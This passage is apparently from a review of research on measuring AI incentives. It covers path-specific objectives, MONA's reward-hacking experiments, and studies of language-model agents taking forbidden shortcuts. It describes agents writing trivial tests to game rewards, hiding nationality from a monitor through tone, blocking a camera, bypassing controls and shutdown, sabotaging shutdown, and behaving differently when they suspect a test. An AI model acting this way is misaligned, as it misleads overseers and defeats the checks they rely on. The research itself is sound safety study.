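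Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. Because accuracy affects how much users change, the researchers compared the two groups at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes above 60 per cent accuracy and smaller changes below it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly accurate recommenders can take advantage of the incentive. A test that used weaker recommenders would have missed the incentive, even though the rules of the environment were the same.

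The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change, so the experiment cannot show how large the incentive is on a real platform. It does show that changing the training algorithm can increase the influence on users even when the performance measure stays the same. Context swapping did not help here. The copies of the environment drifted apart, and a learner moved to a new copy could face an audience with different tastes.

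### Removing the path through users' preferences

Two years later, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, used a version of this recommender to test what happens when designers remove a path from the objective. They divide the environment into ordinary variables $S$ and "delicate" variables $Z$, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. In the original diagram, the agent's action affects $Z$ both directly and through $S$, and $Z$ affects later rewards. The new objective scores each action $a$ by

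$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action $a$ while the delicate variables developed as they would have under a default action $\bar a$. The agent is now optimising in a diagram with no path from its action to $Z$, so by the soundness theorem it has no ICI on $Z$, even though its actions still affect $Z$ in the real environment.

Beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify this quantity without further assumptions, for the reasons given in the previous section. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute it in simulation and suggest three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$: simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or keep $Z$ at its present value. All three remove the ICI as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender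 according to a frozen model of its users is an example of the third.

For example, suppose such an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path would give 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward minus 11 for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
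| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | takes whichever path is best after any accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it assigns the path no value. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

Pushing is worth 9 to the ordinary agent, so a penalty would have to exceed 9 to prevent it. If the reward for the short path were 1,000, a penalty of 11 would no longer be enough, but the path-specific agent would still take the long path. Designers can therefore use the path-specific objective without knowing how strong the incentive is. For the same reason, the agent's good behaviour is not evidence that the original incentive was weak.

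### The change that remains

In the recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the service as a legitimate target. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that population-based training uses for selection, and ran each version with 100 random seeds. All three ways of estimating $Z_{\bar a}$ slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, and simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty changed at about the same rate.

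But users' interests still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose topics at random. In this environment, users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing them the same topics more often, whether or not the system benefits from the drift. The remaining drift is therefore an effect that the recommender has on users without having an ICI.

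These runs let us divide the drift into three parts. The random recommender shows how much drift occurs without any attempt to please users. The extra drift under the path-specific objective is a side effect of recommending well, and the incentive adds the further increase under the ordinary objective, with this training method. That increase measures how much the incentive changes behaviour, not how much utility the agent gains from it. The two can differ. In the earlier recommender calculations, removing a path changed the decision in only one of three cases, even though two had equal ICI effects.

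Path-specific objectives are safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unmotivated behaviour rarely harms it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the articles a user finds most interesting also happened to radicalise that user, a recommender that aimed only to interest people would radicalise them without any incentive to do so. The researchers say stability seems hard to prove, though a single harmful example is enough to disprove it.

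### Removing the paths through later steps

*MONA* applies a related idea to reinforcement learning over several steps. Its theorem, mentioned earlier, rules out an ICI on later states and rewards, which the graph of an ordinary agent admits. At step $i$, a MONA agent maximises

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The later states are still downstream of the action but no longer lead to the agent's utility. The graph does still admit an ICI on the approval, so the agent may have reason to mislead the overseer.

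The paper's experiments are about reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two, the agent is the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which acts twice per episode. The third is a small grid world.

In the first environment, the agent writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote code that passed it without solving the problem. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held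 across ten random seeds.

In the sorting example, the reward includes a penalty of 0.002 per character, and returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it. Both solutions would have passed the trivial tests the agent had written, so the wrong one earned only 0.016 more reward. Training can therefore favour a bad solution over a good one even when the difference in reward is very small.

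In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then decides, from the summary alone, whether to approve it. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicts the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always does. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without nationality is

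$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while an agent that smuggles nationality past the monitor can earn 1. The hidden information is therefore worth up to 0.6 per application, which makes this a rare experiment where the size of the incentive is known in advance. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to describe otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had no noticeable effect on it.

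How the overseer forms its approval matters. In one variant, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the approval. This restores a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the agent's utility. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, although it still optimised one step at a time.

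### Changing how far ahead an agent plans

The grid world, called Camera Dropbox, has two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by blocking the camera with one of them. It gains a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with at most 50 steps, so the hack yields between 0.5 and 1 more reward than the intended behaviour.

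Here the researchers varied the planning horizon, the number of steps of reward that the agent takes into account. An agent with a one-step horizon (MONA) did not learn to block the camera. Agents with longer horizons hacked the reward from more starting positions. With accurate approval, the one-step agent also completed the task as intended. With less accurate approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, although some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

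*MONA* includes one test that separates an agent's incentives from its ability to discover a strategy. The researchers took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. It unlearned the hack and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch. The agent already knew the hack, so ignorance cannot explain why it stopped.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this result, finding reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with ideal approval. These figures measure how often agents hack in one small environment with one set of payoffs. They do not mean that the incentive is at 91.5 per cent of its maximum strength, or that a smaller payoff would reduce hacking proportionately.

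### Rewarded strategies that agents did not learn

*MONA* reports another result that shows why the absence of a behaviour is weak evidence about incentives. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality in its summary. Doing so would also have made the right decision obvious. Yet the ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so it rarely tried the strategy that would have earned the most reward.

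The other result comes from an experiment the team left out of the main comparison. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, each valuing the item more in half of them. Both would have earned more by letting the agent with the higher valuation win each auction for a penny than by bidding against each other. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents tried to coordinate, for example by using the size of the opening bid to signal a high or low valuation, and their rewards jumped when they succeeded. But they never settled on an arrangement and went back to competing, as MONA agents did. The team suspects that the episodes were too long and that training two agents at once made learning unstable.

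The loan agent seldom tried the rewarded behaviour, while the auction agents found it but failed to keep it. In both cases, someone who saw only the final policies could have concluded that the incentive was weak or missing, although the payoffs show otherwise. Someone could also wrongly infer an incentive from behaviour, as with the Q-learner that cooperated even though its stated objective gave it no incentive to do so.

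A better test would start from an agent that already behaves in the unwanted way, as in the grid world, and check whether further training preserves the behaviour. Even this would not be conclusive, because unstable training could destroy a behaviour that the objective rewards.

### Varying the payoff

To measure how behaviour depends on the strength of an incentive, an experimenter must gradually change the reward for the unwanted strategy while keeping the strategy equally easy to learn. None of these studies quite does this. Krueger and colleagues came close when they tried other values of $\beta$, which sets how cooperating changes the agent's immediate reward. Cooperating has no immediate effect on reward when $\beta$ is zero and increases it when $\beta$ is positive. They used these values as baselines to distinguish a systematic tendency to cooperate from chance or poor optimisation.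 But when $\beta$ is positive, even a short-sighted agent should cooperate, so cooperation no longer indicates an unwanted incentive.

*MONA* instead varies the difficulty of the hack. In a version of the grid world with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needs, the longer its planning horizon can be before it starts hacking. However, using more boxes to block the camera leaves fewer to push into the hole unseen, so the reward for hacking probably falls as the difficulty rises.

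Later work covers more environments but doesn't separate these factors. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five algorithms, and found that reward hacking depends strongly on how often the agent receives rewards and how closely those rewards match the true objective. But more frequent rewards also make most strategies easier to learn. Among studies of language models, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) finds that hacking generally increases with task difficulty, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds that models that never cheat on standard tasks do cheat on harder ones.

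A second test environment from Krueger and colleagues would suit an experiment on payoffs. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance at the next step, instead of a variance of $\sigma^2$. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next one, so a far-sighted learner should do it only if

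$$\sigma^2 > 0.25$$

An experimenter could raise $\sigma^2$ gradually from zero and record the value at which trained learners begin to sacrifice current accuracy. If they began only at 0.4, for instance, the gain would have to exceed the loss in current accuracy by 0.15 before that training method produced the behaviour.

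## Experiments with language models

A language model has no stated utility function. Its developers train it on several kinds of data and feedback, and users then add goals in their prompts, so nobody can look up an action's utility. Researchers instead give the model a task, vary how useful an unwanted action is for that task, and count how often the model takes that action.

The *gain* from an action is how much it would improve the result on the task. The *rate* is how often the model takes the action, and the *responsiveness* is how much the rate changes when the gain changes. Suppose a shortcut would raise a model's chance of finishing a task from 50 to 90 per cent, and the model takes it in 6 per cent of runs. The gain is 40 percentage points and the rate is 6 per cent. If the rate is still 6 per cent after the experimenter makes the shortcut useless, the responsiveness is zero, and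 something other than the gain must explain the behaviour.

### Making an action useless

In 2024, Ward and colleagues had already used this logic in a behavioural test of intention, since an agent no longer gains from acting to bring about an outcome that is guaranteed by other means. They applied the test to reinforcement learning agents and language models at a time when other researchers were avoiding the concept of intention. They cite a study that left intent out of its definition of lying because intention was "not clearly defined for LLMs". Their test gives a yes or a no for each outcome, so it can detect responsiveness but not measure its degree.

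*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measures how often models take such actions under eight sets of conditions. Its seven tasks resemble those a remote assistant might receive, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting an analysis before a machine is switched off. The agent types commands and can open files containing policies, logs and tools. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt does not mention. Broadly, the shortcuts involve using resources that belong to someone else, bypassing controls that would pause or stop the work, or keeping hidden records. A program inspects the final state of the system and records separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the shortcut, so the scores do not depend on the agent's account.

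The study tested ten models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and four with open weights. Each model attempted every task three times in each of the eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. The study reports the counts for the baseline and for the variant with a blocked procedure. The other counts in the table follow from the reported differences and total.

| Variant | Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
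|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | forbidden, useful | works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Agent is watched | forbidden, useful | works | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague policy | unclear, useful | works | 14 | 6.7% |
| Critical stakes | forbidden, useful | works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes, existential framing | forbidden, useful | works | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permission | permitted, useful | works | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permission without usefulness | permitted, useless | works | 1 | 0.5% |
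| Blocked procedure | forbidden, useful | blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison for incentives is between the two variants in which the agent is permitted to take the shortcut, because the shortcut helps with the task in only one of them. The rate at which the models take it falls from 8.1 to 0.5 per cent when it is no longer useful. If they took shortcuts merely because they came across them, or because they had misread the policy, the rate should have stayed about the same.

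A split as uneven as 17 to 1 would arise by chance less than once in 6,000 experiments if all the runs were independent, but they are not, because the same models and tasks recur. Each model attempted each task three times per variant, so the 17 cases could come from as few as six combinations of model and task. Across the whole study, three of the seven tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases. The comparison is good evidence that usefulness affects some models' behavior on some tasks, but the 7.6-point figure could change a good deal with another set of tasks.

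Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points over the baseline. In the variants where the procedure worked, agents used it to finish in 95.7 per cent of runs, so a shortcut could raise the chance of finishing by little more than 4 points on average. With the procedure blocked, no agent could finish that way. An agent that cared only about finishing and knew of the shortcut would then always have tried it, but the models did so in fewer than one run in five. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that the size of this effect depends on how each task implements the block and what ways around it the task offers.

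They also report that raising the stakes had no comparable effect. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the gain from a shortcut is the value of finishing multiplied by the increase in the chance of finishing. If that increase is close to zero, doubling the value of finishing hardly changes the gain, so even an agent that responded strongly to incentives would have little reason to behave differently. A better test would raise the stakes when the official procedure is blocked, but none of the eight variants does this.

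Nor do the variants trace out how the rate depends on the gain. They give one comparison with permission and one without, and the two cannot be joined into a single curve. An experimenter could instead let the official procedure succeed with a probability $p$ that the agent knows. If the shortcut always works, its gain is

$$1 - p$$

and lowering $p$ in steps from 1 to 0 would show whether the rate rises steadily, jumps at some threshold or hardly moves.

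### The same gain at different rates

Every model faced the same tasks, but their rates varied widely, so a model's rate depends on the model as well as on the incentive in the task. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. The eight models from other developers together took it in 2.2 per cent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. The gap between the two groups was 14.8 percentage points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled the tasks to test how far this gap depended on any of them, and the interval ran from 5.2 to 26.6 points.

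The rate also depends on the wording. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models attempted the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common, with the official procedure blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating in the prompt exactly what the policy forbade. Neither addition changed whether the shortcut would finish the task. A third version removed most of the gain from the shortcut by giving the agents an approved way to report the obstacle and counting the report as a finished task. It also resulted in 4 of 18. With so few runs, the three versions could still differ in their real effects, but the results show that changing the wording can shift the rate as much as changing the gain.

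Older experiments ran into the same difficulty. In some of them, models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but later analysis attributed much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite these results as the reason they put most of the pressure into files and tools and compare variants that differ in one respect.

Three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested, classified what the agents did in the 86 cases. In 83 of them, the record supported the view that the agent took the shortcut for the sake of the task. The agent had usually tried the official procedure first (74 cases), and in 78 cases it cited the task to explain the shortcut. The remaining three of the 86 look like errors or doubtful cases in the automatic scoring. No human has validated these classifications, and a model's explanation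 of its behaviour may not be the real cause. Still, the tendency to take the shortcut after the official procedure stalls is what one would expect from the comparison between variants.

### Elasticity

Economists measure responsiveness by elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, applies the idea to AI assistants that work for the same owner over a long period. The owner can adjust several levers, among them the size of the model, its thinking budget, its permissions, how often someone checks its work, and a bonus for success, paid in computing credits. The elasticity of a lever $\ell$ is

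$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\Delta \text{ROI}/\text{ROI}}{\Delta \ell/\ell}$$

where ROI, the return on investment, is the value of the tasks the agent completes divided by the cost of running it. Su requires the experimenter to change one lever at random across comparable tasks and hold the others fixed, because the tasks that receive a larger budget in ordinary use are likely to differ from the rest.

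Su then proves that if two sets of terms give an agent the same available actions and the same payoffs, the same actions are optimal under both. The proof takes one line, because the agent's problem is the same in both cases, and Su calls the result trivial but useful as a diagnosis. Su concludes that an incentive that does not enter the agent's decision problem, such as a budget the agent cannot spend, has zero elasticity.

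The proof concerns the agent's action, while elasticity concerns the owner's return, so the step from the proof to the conclusion needs some care. Suppose an owner secretly doubles the spending on checks. The agent acts as before, but costs rise and ROI falls, so the elasticity is not zero. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses optimally, but a language model may react to a sentence that changes none of its options or payoffs, as Su acknowledges.

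The reverse inference is not valid either. Su estimated elasticities in a simulation, where the agent follows a formula that Su wrote.

| Lever | Change | Effect on ROI | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | level 3.64 to 1 | −74.6% | 1.03 |
| Thinking depth | 1.16 to 2.05 | −22.9% | −0.30 |
| Bonus rate | 0.50 to 0.75 | +1.7% | 0.04 |

In the simulation's formula, a larger bonus increases the agent's return to effort, so the bonus does enter the agent's decision. Its elasticity is statistically indistinguishable from zero because the extra effort has little effect on ROI. The bonus is therefore a counterexample to Su's claim that such results identify levers that never reach the agent's decision problem. The large elasticity of permissions need not reflect a change in motivation, because an agent without the necessary permission cannot do the task. Elasticity in this sense measures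 how much a lever matters to the owner. Measuring the strength of an incentive would require putting the agent's behaviour in the numerator.

Su's experiment with real language models used two models and 60 tasks of four kinds (scheduling, combining data from tables, answering questions from documents, and planning). Half of the 240 runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a prompt saying that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, Su varied the resources. Under the fixed allocation, the smaller model had one attempt at every task. Under the other allocation, the more valuable tasks went to the larger model with more room for reasoning, and every task received an outside check and a second attempt after a failure. The experiment did not estimate elasticities.

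| Prompt | Success with fixed allocation | Success with extra resources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive | 86.7% | 100% |

The persuasive prompt had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). Under the neutral prompt, the extra resources raised the success rate in scheduling from 60 to 100 per cent. The cost over all tasks was 4.8 times as high, and ROI fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

Three of the four kinds of task had a success rate of 100 per cent in every condition, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show an improvement. Fifteen tasks are too few to show that persuasion has no effect. The improvement from extra resources is not a response to an incentive, because Su replaced the model with a larger one and allowed a retry for the scheduling tasks. The experiment did not test whether the smaller model would do better when offered an incentive.

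The single-author preprint also contains inconsistencies. Its abstract reports a p-value of 0.008 for the rise from 60 to 100 per cent in scheduling. In the body, that is the p-value for the comparison over all tasks under the persuasive prompt, and the value under the neutral prompt is 0.032. The success rates by task type imply 88.3 per cent for the persuasive prompt with fixed allocation, not the reported 86.7 per cent. Su describes the study as controlled evidence rather than a field test, and proposes a preregistered replication with harder tasks. Until someone runs that replication, the work offers a definition and an experimental protocol, but almost no evidence about how strongly language models respond to incentives.

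### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A different group of measures asks how far a system pursues a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it by prediction: a system is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its decisions by supposing that it is trying to achieve the goal. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. Together these policies, the set $\Pi_U$, describe how agents of every level of competence would behave if they pursued the utility function $U$ and had no other tendencies. The score of an actual policy $\pi$ is the accuracy of the best prediction from this set, compared with guessing at random:

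$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of options at decision $D$, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

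$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying every utility by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. They wanted this property because such changes do not affect which goal the agent has. But it also means the score cannot measure the size of an incentive. For example, the mouse gets the same score whether the cheese is worth 1 unit of utility or 1,000.

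The three recommenders in the earlier worked example show that the two measures can differ widely. All of them always showed provocative posts, but the ICI effect through users' opinions was 0.5 in Cases A and B and only 0.0005 in Case C. Provocative posts are also the better way to produce strong opinions, so we can predict each recommender's choice perfectly by assuming that it wants strong opinions. All three therefore have the maximum score of 0.69 for goal-directedness towards opinion, even though the recommender in Case C gains almost nothing from strong opinions.

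The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and computed the score of an optimal policy for each size. The score fell as the area grew, even though the policy was always optimal, because more policies would reach the goal by accident.

One theorem connects the measure to ICIs. If a set of variables d-separates the decision from a target, and the score allows for any utility function over those variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards them as towards the target. If posts could affect clicks only through opinions, a recommender that pursued clicks would score at least as high for pursuing opinions as for pursuing clicks. An observer might then be unable to tell whether the recommender pursued opinions as a means or as an end.

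MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in the grid world. The choice of target is a particular problem for language models. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs, so the researchers see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

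A model can fail to achieve a goal because it is incapable, which a score based on behaviour alone may mistake for a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant capabilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

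$R$ is the result on the task. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, even if they are modest, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random.

The experiments estimate what a model is capable of by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model may measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then calculates how tall the towers would be if the model chose blocks with the accuracy it showed in that test.

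For example, two blocks chosen at random from five have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to build towers of 17.3 centimetres but builds towers of 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Besides the tower task, they used three others. One required hard thinking about how to divide blocks into two towers of equal height, another added the work of building them despite random disturbances, and the last combined everything. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

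The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured a block significantly fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. The models often skipped further measurements even though the task did not penalize them and they had positive value of information for the goal in the prompt whenever they might have changed the choice of blocks.

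Prompts only partly changed this. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter. The encouraging prompt raised its performance on the tower task and the discouraging one lowered it, most clearly with five blocks, but even the encouraged model performed far below its capability. Su's persuasive prompt had no detectable effect, but most of Su's tasks could not have shown one.

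Like MEG, this score does not change if someone multiplies all the results by 100, because the factor cancels. It also covers the whole task, so a model that scores 0.65 might neglect one valuable step entirely or do every step a little carelessly. To measure one incentive, an experimenter would have to change the value of a single step and see how the model's effort on it changed.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones, and that it understands how the parts fit together. The records mostly support the second assumption. Long conversations can also make models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts within one conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the full task, so length alone does not explain the shortfall.

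### What the model is pursuing

Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block 20 times. A low score may therefore reflect strong pursuit of a different goal.

The same problem affects the shortcut rates. Suppose a model values finishing a task at 1 and breaking a policy at $-c$, and a forbidden shortcut raises the chance of finishing by $g$. The model takes the shortcut if

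$$g > c$$

GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, even when the official procedure was blocked and $g$ was close to 1. On this account its $c$ is at least about 1, but the experiment cannot show whether it is 1.1 or 100. The experiment also cannot show that the model values finishing the task. In one blocked run, GPT-5.5 did what the policy allowed, reported that the problem remained and left the task unfinished. If the model aimed to serve the user within the rules, it succeeded by doing this, and the shortcut offered no gain.

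An incentive depends on the causal graph as well as the utility, and the experimenter's graph may differ from how the model represents the task. The experimenter's graph for a blocked task has a path from taking the shortcut to finishing the task. In one such run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning included "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test", and it followed the policy. Its graph apparently had a second path, from taking the shortcut to failing the test. The model may be responding to an incentive that the experimenter did not intend to create and that would be absent if the model treated the situation as real.

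It is hard to establish how often this happens. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' readable text for signs that they suspected a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs (0.65 per cent). In ten of these, the model did not take the shortcut. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and some of the reasoning was encrypted, so the true number could be much higher. Comparing two variants removes some of the bias if suspicion is equally common in both. It will not remove all of it if a blocked procedure itself looks like a test.

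Looking inside the model may help with this problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, simple programs meant to read information from a model's internal activations. Researchers use the probes to look for the model's beliefs about the state of its environment and its plans over several steps, so that they can judge its actions against what it appears to believe. To study incentives in the same way, researchers would find out whether the model represents the shortcut as a way to finish the task, and then calculate the gain using the model's representation of the situation instead of the experimenter's.
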